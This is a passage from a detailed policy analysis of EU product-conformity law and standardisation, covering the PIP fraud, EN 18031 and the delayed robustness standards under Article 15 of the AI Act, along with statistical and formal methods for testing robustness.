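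The law requires outside assessment partly because a maker's claims may be false, so a check that works only on honest makers adds little. Defenders of the New Approach can fairly say that PIP committed fraud and that no standard was at fault. Industrial gel breached the existing safety standards, and a stricter standard would not have stopped a company that forged its invoices. Informa Pharma Intelligence's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018) noted that the final criminal ruling even recognised TÜV as a victim. But if the weak shell caused the ruptures, using the approved gel would not have prevented them.

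An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by approving the documents and the development process without checking that the model in service is the one described in the file. PIP's gel purchases left a trace in its accounts, but a developer can replace a model without buying anything, so the auditor would need access to the running system.

### Tighter rules, and notified bodies without staff

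In 2017 the EU replaced the Medical Devices Directive with a stricter regulation. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. Only a notified body's own employees may make the final decision on a certificate.

That last rule does not apply to most other products. In its 2022 evaluation of the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the European Commission found that some member states had extended the rule to all their notified bodies, while others let subcontractors make the decision. In some global certification groups, contracted staff outside the EU made it. Among the bodies that assess marine equipment, the Commission found "letterbox" companies with no permanent full-time staff in the country that had designated them.

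During the Covid-19 pandemic, national authorities and industry associations complained about a notified body that certified protective face masks. The body was accredited but had outsourced almost all of its work. The masks also led to many notifications on Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. The Commission wrote to the accreditation body, and the notified body's designation expired and was not renewed.

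Supervision seems to have become stricter. Authorities suspended or withdrew two to four designations a year from 2010 to 2012, then 72 in 2013, 160 in 2016 and 37 in 2020. The Commission credits the NLF for the increase, but its database had no category for suspensions before 2013, so a change in record-keeping may explain part of the jump.

### Radio equipment: a law that waited for its standards

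The closest precedent for AI is the cybersecurity of radio equipment, because it concerns software that people try to defeat. In October 2021 the Commission activated three essential requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive for products such as connected toys, baby monitors and smartwatches. These products must not harm networks, must protect personal data and privacy, and must guard against fraud. The requirements were due to apply from 1 August 2024.

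The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2022 and gave them until the end of September 2023, about 14 months. They asked for at least nine more months. In July 2023 the Commission postponed the requirements by a year. It explained in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) that the subject was very complex and that nobody had written harmonised standards on it before. It acknowledged that standards were not compulsory, but said that compliance would be "very cumbersome" without them.

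The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023) summarises 45 responses to a consultation, 36 of them from industry. Some respondents opposed the delay, saying that wireless devices were insecure and needed protection urgently, while others asked for a longer one. Some testing laboratories said they were ready. The Commission replied that with standards, manufacturers could assess their own products and notified bodies would have a benchmark. Experts from the member states unanimously backed the delay.

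In 1985 the Council wanted essential requirements to be precise enough for a certification body to apply directly if no standard existed. These requirements evidently fell short, because a duty to protect privacy sets a goal without a test for whether a product meets it. The legal protection therefore had to wait for standards that were officially voluntary.

The European Commission had reason to fear a bottleneck, because one had occurred when the Radio Equipment Directive itself began to apply. About a third of the updated standards had not yet appeared in the Official Journal, according to an industry association quoted in the Commission's evaluation. Manufacturers that could not rely on a cited standard needed a notified body to assess their products, and the rush of applications caused extra costs and delays.

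### What EN 18031 left open

The standards bodies delivered the three-part standard EN 18031 in 2024. Part 1 covers internet-connected radio equipment in general, part 2 covers equipment that handles personal data, including toys and childcare products, and part 3 covers equipment that handles money. The reference appeared in the Official Journal on 30 January 2025, six months before the new deadline. The process took nearly two and a half years from the request, compared with an average of six years for harmonised standards.

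However, the European Commission attached restrictions, which *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) explains. The Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* covers the practical consequences.

| Subject | Parts | What the standard contained | The Commission's objection | Consequence for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 1, 2 and 3 | An option to let users go without a password | The risk of unauthorised access remains | No presumption if the maker uses this option |
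| Parental control | 2 | A choice of access controls for toys and childcare products | Some of them may be incompatible with control by a parent or guardian | No presumption unless the product ensures such control |
| Secure updates | 3 | A choice of digital signatures, secure communication, access control or other methods | No single method is enough to protect financial assets | No presumption on this point, and a notified body is compulsory |
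| Explanatory sections | 1, 2 and 3 | "Rationale" and "guidance" with reasons and examples | These sections set no specifications | No presumption from these sections, but self-assessment remains possible |

The restrictions on passwords and parental control are easy to meet. A maker who requires a password or builds in parental control keeps the presumption of conformity and can assess the product without a notified body. The restriction on updates is more serious, because a maker of equipment covered by that clause must go to a notified body whatever the design, and that body has no cited criterion to apply. When the Commission wrote its guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the Directive.

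All three substantive objections arise because the drafters listed options and let the maker choose, even where some choices would not meet the legal requirement. A machinery standard can avoid this by specifying a distance that applies to every guard. For software updates, the drafters named kinds of protection but did not say which combination would be strong enough. A robustness standard that lets an AI provider choose from a list of safeguards would be open to the same objection.

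The Commission's check found the gaps before the presumption took effect. However, it came at the end of the process, when the Commission could exclude a weak clause but had little time to obtain a better one. The rules are also unlikely to last long. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) reported on their repeal in December 2025, months after they began to apply.

### Construction products

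Delay affected the entire construction sector. Under the Construction Products Regulation of 2011, if a cited standard covers a product, the maker must use it to declare how the product performs, for instance in a fire. The maker cannot simply replace an outdated standard with a better method, whereas a maker of radio equipment without a suitable standard can turn to a notified body.

In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled in the James Elliott case that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Commission then examined new standards more strictly and left many construction standards uncited in the EU's Official Journal, so companies had to keep using the old editions. In 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that allows the Commission to set technical specifications itself if the standards bodies do not deliver suitable standards.

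For AI, compulsory standards would give authorities a common measure, but they could also tie providers to tests that newer attacks had already defeated.

### Products that ignore the rules

Even an excellent standard has no effect on a seller who ignores it. For most consumer products, market surveillance is the only outside check. Toys and electrical goods regularly appear in Safety Gate, the system national authorities use to warn one another about dangerous products.

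As with machinery, such figures cannot show how many products comply, because inspectors usually look for goods they already suspect and some countries inspect little. In its evaluation, the European Commission used Safety Gate data to assess how well the NLF protected people, but noted that national inspection practices and the growth of online sales from outside the EU strongly influenced the results.

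Online sales also make it harder to find someone to hold responsible. The NLF gives duties to manufacturers, importers and distributors, but a consumer who orders a toy directly from abroad may deal with none of them inside the EU. According to the European Commission's *New Legislative Framework for Products*, the EU therefore added definitions in 2019 for other businesses, such as companies that store and ship goods for foreign sellers. In *New technologies and new digital solutions for improved safety of products*, a study for the European Parliament, Coatanroch, Nausedaite and colleagues (2022) found that new technologies can also obscure which duties fall on the producer and which on the distributor.

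National authorities told the Commission's evaluators that slow citation of standards also complicates market surveillance and puts law-abiding companies at a disadvantage. Without a cited standard, inspectors have no agreed test for whether a product meets a broad requirement.

AI systems would be harder to inspect than toys. An inspector can buy a toy anonymously and send it to a laboratory. A recruitment filter may run on a company's own servers, so outsiders cannot buy a copy or see which version is in use. An authority would have to learn that the system exists, get access to it and find staff who can test it.

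### What the 2022 evaluation found

The European Commission's evaluation of the NLF covered 2014 to 2020. Two consultancies compared the texts of 23 product laws with the common template, surveyed and interviewed companies, authorities and notified bodies, and held a workshop to check the results. The Commission judged the NLF effective on four objectives: strengthening the New Approach, making product laws more consistent, improving conformity assessment and making the CE marking clearer.

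Most of the evidence on performance was opinion. Of 207 respondents, 84% considered harmonised standards an effective voluntary way to meet the essential requirements. Of 135 who answered a question on notified bodies, 79% thought the rules ensured these bodies' competence at least to a moderate extent. But only 34 of 135 thought the rules were very clear about which work a notified body must do itself.

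Opinions also varied with respondents' roles. Among national accreditation bodies, 80% thought the NLF had made product laws much more consistent. Agreement was among the lowest for the officials who deal with unsafe products and weak notified bodies, at 29% of market surveillance authorities and 26% of the authorities that designate notified bodies. Each group had only about 20 respondents, and the Commission suggested that accreditation bodies were more positive because their own procedures are more uniform.

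The evaluation excluded the market surveillance rules, which the EU had already reviewed, and most of the standardisation system, which it planned to review separately. Its favourable verdict therefore provides little evidence about late standards or unsafe imports. The Commission noted that its proposals for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation had already departed from the NLF template in order to deal with products that change after sale.

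In *The New Legislative Framework (NLF) evaluation*, the European employers' federation BusinessEurope calls the framework "a great success" and broadly able to cope with digital products. An expert group that advises the Commission on simplifying EU law similarly suggested "Don't fix what isn't broken", and also asked for an evaluation of notified bodies.

Harmonised standards let companies sell one design across the whole EU, and none of the failures described here cancels that benefit. But BusinessEurope also wants the Commission to stop treating these standards as part of EU law, and the experience with EN 18031 counts against relaxing scrutiny. If the Commission had cited the text as the committee delivered it, a connected device that let its user go without a password could have had a presumption of conformity with the EU's cybersecurity requirements.

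## What does the AI Act leave to standards on robustness, and how far have they got?

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the requirement on robustness, along with those on accuracy and cybersecurity. It has fewer than 400 words and contains no figures, which is normal for the New Approach because it leaves the figures to harmonised standards. No such standard exists yet for AI robustness. CEN and CENELEC opened a separate project for one in August 2026, more than three years after the Commission first asked for it.

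### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 8, the provider must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Suppose a recruitment filter ranks the same CV differently when it arrives as a scan instead of a text file. The Act does not specify how often this may happen, or whether the provider has to test for it. Every system's error rate also varies from month to month, and the Act does not specify how much variation is compatible with performing "consistently".

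Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies, but sets no deadline. The legislators evidently knew that the methods were unfinished when they made the requirement binding. In machinery, by contrast, measuring tools and failure statistics existed long before there was a Directive.

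Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. An employer choosing between two recruitment filters should therefore find a statement about robustness in both sets of instructions, but the statements may be hard to compare if each provider chose its own test.

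The main duty on robustness is in paragraph 4, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which allows a trade-off against cost or accuracy that "as resilient as possible" rules out. A standard has to settle which requirement governs a given design decision.

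The paragraph suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one solution. Redundancy worked for the guard door because its two channels were unlikely to fail together. But two models trained on the same data may well make the same mistake at the same time. The Act has no equivalent of the machinery standard's points system for common-cause failure.

Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A recruitment filter can create such a loop if it learns from the careers of people hired on its recommendation, because it has no data on how the rejected candidates would have done. The Act also leaves it to the standard to determine how much of this effect may remain.

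Paragraph 5 deals with attackers. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the data used for training
- model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components used in training
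- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which extract protected information
- flaws in the model itself

The split between paragraphs 4 and 5 depends on intent. Paragraph 4 applies if dirt on a camera lens makes a system misread an image, and paragraph 5 applies if someone causes the same mistake by sticking a patch on an object. The weakness in the model may be identical, but the Act treats the first case as robustness and the second as cybersecurity, and the standards bodies have given them to different working groups.

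### Who checks the result?

Article 40 applies the presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems. Article 43 determines whether anyone outside the provider's company examines the system before sale, depending mainly on what the system is for. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, and a separate route covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

| Type of system | Assessment before sale | What a cited standard changes |
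|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied cited standards | The provider may assess the system alone |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections (points 2 to 8) | The provider alone | The procedure stays the same, but an authority must disprove conformity |
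| AI in products such as lifts and toys | The procedure in the law on that product | The maker may use an option to avoid a notified body only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI Act's requirements |

The recruitment filter is in the middle row. Its provider writes the technical documentation, checks the system against the Act and signs the declaration. The provider also decides what robustness means for the filter, unless a standard written by outsiders sets at least some of the terms. Even then, nobody outside the company checks before sale that the provider has kept to them. The quality of the robustness standard matters most in these seven areas, because for most systems it will be the only outside influence on the assessment.

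The rule is stricter for the biometric systems in point 1, which identify people remotely (for example by their faces), recognise emotions or sort people by sensitive characteristics. The provider needs a notified body if no harmonised standard exists or if it has applied only part of one. It also needs one for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt, can take the place of a standard here. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

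A provider of biometric systems can't rely on self-assessment until the Commission cites a standard that covers robustness, unless common specifications fill the gap. Without either, a notified body must assess the system and has only the wording of Article 15 to apply. Once the Commission cites a standard, there will be a criterion for robustness, but the notified body's assessment will become optional. A weak clause on robustness would therefore do more harm in biometrics than anywhere else in Annex III, because it would release providers from an assessment they must now undergo.

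### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its first standardisation request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act. It replaced it on 23 June 2025 with M/613, which follows the final legal text. Robustness is seventh on the list of ten subjects.

An early version of the standardisation request, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), called for specifications that considered the sources of errors and faults, the system's interaction with its environment, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The robustness section of the request now in force, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), calls only for specifications that cover everything in Article 15(4). The Act leaves the detail to the standard,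 but the request refers the drafters back to the Act, and neither specifies which disturbances a system must withstand or how much loss of performance is tolerable.

The Commission asked for more on accuracy than on robustness, although it could have asked for the same on both. The standards must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics. Where justified, the standards must also establish tools and metrics for particular kinds of system, to be compared with "suitably defined levels".

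Some of the request's general requirements do help. Where applicable, the standards must include objectively verifiable criteria and testing procedures. They must focus on the specific risks of high-risk AI, including systems that continue to learn. But the drafters may still base specifications on process or method, so they can regulate how a provider works without setting what the system must achieve, as the machinery drafters did for software.

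Two other passages could weaken a robustness standard. One defines the state of the art as technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. This sensibly protects providers from having to adopt unproven techniques. But an attack can work on products as soon as someone publishes it, possibly years before a defence becomes accepted practice.

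In the other passage, the European Commission accepts that drafters cannot consider every purpose. It asks them to cover at least a range of technical solutions from which the manufacturer can choose, and "possibly" to add guidance on how to choose. A robustness standard that followed this part of the request literally could face the same objections the Commission raised to EN 18031, unless its binding clauses specify which solutions suit which risks.

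### What the Joint Research Centre expects

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, described what it wanted from the standards' drafters in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published soon after the Act entered into force in August 2024. The paper does not bind the Commission, but it is more specific than the Commission's standardisation request.

According to the brief, standards might be unable to list every technique for robustness or prescribe how to measure it for every system. It instead proposes a core of horizontal requirements covering the criteria and priorities by which a provider selects its robustness measures, the conditions under which it tests them, and how it monitors and reports the results. The provider would then define robustness metrics to fit the system's intended use and risks.

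For a recruitment filter, such a standard might require the provider to identify the kinds of CV the filter will meet, justify a measure of how far its rankings may vary between them, and run the test under documented conditions. An auditor could check each step, but the provider would still largely decide how much variation is acceptable. In EN ISO 13849-1, the committee made that kind of decision itself. The Joint Research Centre would have the AI committee regulate how providers reason about robustness and leave much of the result to the providers, who have to pay for it.

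The authors tried to limit this freedom, writing that a large number of abstract or open requirements would be "highly counterproductive". They wanted the standards to define precisely what makes a system trustworthy, in a way that others can verify. The standards should also protect the health, safety and rights of individuals, whereas existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI. The authors also wanted security objectives for the whole system, because defences built into a single component, such as the model, may fail.

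These aims conflict. A requirement that fits a recruitment filter, a face recognition system and a lift has to be general, and the more general it is, the less an inspector can verify with it. In machinery, type C standards resolved this problem. The brief mentions work on accuracy standards for language and computer vision systems, but no similar plan for robustness.

### Missed deadlines and a shorter procedure

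The Commission's 2022 draft of M/593 would have required standards on all ten subjects by the end of January 2025, but the final version allowed until April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the April deadline. M/613 then set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. The standards bodies had two months to update their work programme, so the plan was due about a week before the standards. They missed the 31 August deadline too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

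The Commission attributed the delay to the subjects being technically complex and new, the same explanation it had given for radio equipment. The Joint Research Centre also saw a problem in the committee, where agreeing on what each standard should cover had tested "the limits of decision-making processes".

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC stopped registering AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for a task group of JTC 21. Two weeks later, their technical boards adopted further measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed the vote at public enquiry,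 the organisations could publish it without the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Under this shortcut, CEN-CENELEC will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard instead of revising the draft before publication. A fault that someone pointed out during the enquiry could therefore appear in the published text, and the Commission's check before citation would be the last chance to stop that text from gaining a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC called the measure temporary and stressed that the enquiry remains open to all their national members and stakeholders.

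### The first standard to arrive

EN 18286, the first candidate for publication straight after the enquiry, did not get the votes it needed. The draft sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures the provider uses to develop, check and monitor its AI systems. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft fell short both in the number of national members in favour and in the vote weighted by population. It attracted 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March to settle disputes over the replies. With a positive vote, the standards organisations could have published the draft and left the comments for a second edition.

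The formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (iTeh Standards, 2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation of the digital economy, dates the text's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The Commission thus needed about three months after adoption for its final check. Most of the three years and five months since the first request had gone into writing the text and agreeing on it.

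EN 18286 changes much less for robustness than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, including procedures for testing. An auditor can use it to check that a company has a procedure for robustness tests and follows it, but it does not determine what an AI system must withstand. An approved quality system did not stop the breast implant maker PIP from selling defective implants.

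### The law waits again

The EU postponed the deadline for companies because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Its preamble says that delays in preparing standards, setting up national authorities and arranging conformity assessment contributed to higher compliance costs than expected.

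The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Until then, the provider of a recruitment filter has no duty under Article 15 to make it robust. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU has postponed product requirements twice in three years because voluntary standards were not ready, first for the cybersecurity of radio equipment and then for AI.

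The same law narrowed the range of products that Article 15 will reach. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The EU has now clarified that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A function that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance does not count. The provider's own description of the system's purpose will therefore carry more weight in deciding whether the robustness requirement applies. The law also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation.

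### Where the robustness standard stands

The standards bodies first planned to cover five of the Commission's ten subjects in a single document, the AI trustworthiness framework. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, lists the five as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By May 2025 the committee had split the document, and accuracy and robustness became Part 2, numbered prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft).

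In early 2026 this part seemed nearly ready for enquiry. The working group had dealt with the comments on its draft and held its last meetings about disputed points on 28 and 30 January. According to ETUC, the final version was due to go to the Commission around the time the February newsletter appeared.

The committee then rearranged the series. In March the Serbian standards institute, ISS, listed a new part on transparency and human oversight in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By July, Part 1 covered logging, Part 2 transparency and Part 3 human oversight. Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), included neither accuracy nor robustness among the committee's major standards in development. Both returned as new projects on 4 August 2026, accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. The German register's entry for Part 5, DIN's *AI trustworthiness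 framework*, contains no draft or summary.

The reason for the split does not appear in these records, but the split matches the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects. Judging only by the timing, the joint draft may also have run into difficulty around the Commission's review. For Part 5, the experts can reuse what they had written for Part 2.

The renumbering has caused some confusion. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary beneath the title describes transparency, so this is probably not the robustness text. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, has published a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards exist. The guide names prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard.

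Standards on other subjects have advanced further. The enquiry drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the cybersecurity standard both date from May 2026. The logging draft went to enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and DIN took comments on human oversight until 7 October.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | cited on 14 October 2026 |
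| Risk management | prEN 18228 | enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft dated January 2027 |
| Accuracy | Part 4 of EN 18229 | project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | Part 5 of EN 18229 | project begun on 4 August 2026 |

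The part of Article 15 on cybersecurity may have a standard before the part on robustness does. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows paragraph 5 closely. It has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Others cover adversarial testing, what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and which events in a system's life trigger new tests. The clause on acceptance criteria, which should define when a test result is good enough, shares one page with three others. It can hardly contain limits for each attack and each type of system, so the provider will probably have to set them, as the Joint Research Centre expected.

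If the Commission cites this standard first, a provider could gain a presumption of conformity for protection against deliberate attacks even though there is no agreed test for dirt, faults or unfamiliar inputs. These ordinary disturbances affect every system in use, whether or not anyone attacks it.

According to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was still the only requested standard that had been published on 21 October 2026. It was cited eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, the enquiry on robustness would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the Commission to cite the standard by 2 December 2027, and providers would then have no time to apply it before their duties began. A positive vote at enquiry could save some months by removing the need for a formal vote. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend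 it before the robustness standard is finished.

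## Can robustness be written as a requirement that can be tested?

A standard can make robustness testable if it specifies a measure of performance, a disturbance and the largest acceptable loss of performance. Engineers already know how to run such tests for many disturbances, but they have no test for robustness in general and cannot calculate it from a system's parts the way machinery designers do. The experts writing the planned robustness standard therefore have to decide which disturbances to include and whether to set any limits themselves.

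### Robustness of what, and to what?

Testers can't work from the usual definition of robustness. A draft standard on statistical testing (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines it as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No product can do that. Any camera system, for example, fails if mud covers the lens. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the definition with two questions: which aspect of performance must remain stable ("robustness of what"), and which disturbances must it withstand ("robustness to what")?

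The first question matters because performance can be measured in several ways, and a system can remain stable on one measure while failing on another. A filter that selects videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. In a shop's system for spotting thieves, false alarms are acceptable as long as it misses few thieves.

A standard also has to specify whether a robust system must keep the same average accuracy when the format of its input changes, or give each person the same result. Suppose a recruitment filter shortlists 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 20 of the names change when the same CVs arrive as scans instead of text files. If the 20 newly shortlisted applicants are as well qualified as the people they replaced, average accuracy stays the same and a test of accuracy would not detect the change. Comparing each applicant's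 two results would show 40 changed decisions.

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the second question with two medical imaging studies. In both, a neural network classified images for signs of disease. A neural network is a model made of many layers of simple calculations whose settings come from training data.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | microscope slides of tissue | chest X-rays |
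| Training data | the Cancer Genome Atlas, a research collection | a hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Disturbance | six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths | a change from Chinese to American patient data |
| Measure | ability to tell diseased from healthy images before and after, and the share of attacks that succeeded | ability to tell diseased from healthy images before and after |

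Passing a test in one column is no evidence that a model would pass a test in the other. The kidney model could resist every attack and still fail at a hospital that stains its slides differently, and the X-ray model could work well in America and still fail under a small malicious change.

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to context, because tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology and the X-ray model is expected to be used on new populations. But the researchers' interests probably influenced the choice of tests too. Both risks apply to both models, since slides also vary between hospitals and someone could tamper with an X-ray. Article 15 of the AI Act covers both kinds of disturbance, in paragraphs 4 and 5, so a provider who tested only the more likely one would leave half of the requirement untested.

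### Statistical tests

The main international reference is ISO/IEC 24029, a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. It distinguishes three types of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of disturbed inputs, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023), became a European document in December 2023, but it is a technical report that only provides background on existing methods. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026), in *Review of EU and international standards*, list it as non-harmonised and optional. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and the ISO/IEC vote on it closed in April 2026.

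Under the draft, an organisation first describes the system's domain, meaning the range of inputs it should handle. It then lists the disturbances it expects and, before testing, sets and justifies a threshold for the drop in performance under each. Next, it measures performance on normal and disturbed data, applying the disturbances one at a time where possible and then in meaningful combinations. If performance drops by less than the threshold, the system counts as robust in that respect.

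In another method in the draft, a tester alters individual inputs, for instance by adding typing errors to a sentence, and counts how often the output changes. This suits the recruitment filter because the tester can submit each CV as a text file and as a scan, then compare the results without knowing who deserves the job.

The draft gives detailed instructions on choosing and documenting data, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for any use. Each organisation must set its own thresholds based on the task, the context and good practice.

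A statistical test also needs a large enough sample. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe a formula that makers of medical devices widely use to validate pass-or-fail inspections. It gives the number of tests, n, that a system must pass in a row:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically want 95% confidence that the system is right at least 99% of the time. Showing this takes 299 tests without an error (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, rounded up). At the same confidence level, showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 error-free tests, and 99.99% takes 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate therefore requires about ten times as many tests.

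For a system that inspects pacemakers for faults, each of the 299 tests needs a faulty part, and a good factory produces few. Manufacturers may use artificial defects if real ones are unavailable, but the calculation then supports a conclusion only about artificial defects, which may not resemble real ones.

The result of any statistical test holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. If a recruitment filter treats both CVs the same in each of 299 pairs from German office workers, its provider has good evidence about how it treats German office workers but very little about how it treats Spanish nurses.

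A change in the mix of inputs can lower a system's accuracy even when no individual input is unusual. The draft describes a speech recognition system designed for equal numbers of men and women that later serves a group that is 80% men. If the system recognised 96% of women's words and 88% of men's, its overall accuracy would fall from 92% to 89.6%.

ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft that methods for estimating how often a robustness property fails are "not sound", in the technical sense that they can confirm a property that does not hold. A statistical test can miss a rare failure, and a larger sample makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

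### Why a neural network has no failure rate like a switch's

The designer of the guard-door circuit described earlier could calculate its rate of dangerous failures, 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, from data on its parts instead of waiting for it to fail.

A neural network's settings, called weights, don't wear out, and none of them has a failure rate of its own. Given the same input, a network will usually make the same mistake again. How often it fails therefore depends on which inputs it receives, so its failure rate can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, even if the network stays the same. Engineers have no accepted method for deriving that rate from the network's design.

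The alternative is to run the system and count its failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

If the failure rate λ is 3/T, the chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller. So after T hours without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/T.

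Performance level d for machinery requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years. A hundred copies running in parallel would need almost three and a half years, and they would have to run in varied and realistic conditions, because copies that all receive the same inputs provide little more evidence than one. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. Demonstrating the failure rate estimated for the guard door would take nearly 19 million hours.

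Simulation can shorten the test, but the result then applies only to the simulated world. The count is also valid only if the system doesn't change during the test, and few software products go three years without changes.

Designers can avoid the problem if a conventional device can prevent the harm. A light curtain can stop a robot whenever a person comes too close, whatever the robot's vision system detects. The standard can then require a very low failure rate for the light curtain, which engineers can calculate, and allow a much higher one for the AI. A recruitment filter has no such backup. A human reviewer may catch some of its mistakes, but reviewers have no published failure rates, and they may never see the applicants the filter rejected.

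### Formal proof and the certified radius

Formal methods avoid the sampling problem within the range they cover. ISO/IEC (2023) explain in Part 2 of the series that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness but only formal analysis can prove it. An engineer describes the network as a mathematical function, states the property it should have, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

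The property may be local or global. A local property concerns one input, for instance that the network still recognises a particular picture of a car after any rotation of up to five degrees. A proof for that picture does not cover other pictures. A global property covers every possible input and is easier to state when each input has a clear meaning, as in Part 2's example of systems that prevent collisions between aircraft. An individual pixel has no such meaning, so it is hard to specify which combinations of pixels a camera system should be able to handle.

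For local properties, a common form of guarantee is the certified radius. It is a distance around an input within which the classifier's answer provably can't change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for any image classifier, however large. The method works in four steps:

1. Take an image and make many copies, each with random noise added to every colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness.
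2. Let the original classifier label each copy.
3. Give the most frequent label as the answer. This voting procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to it and not to the original.
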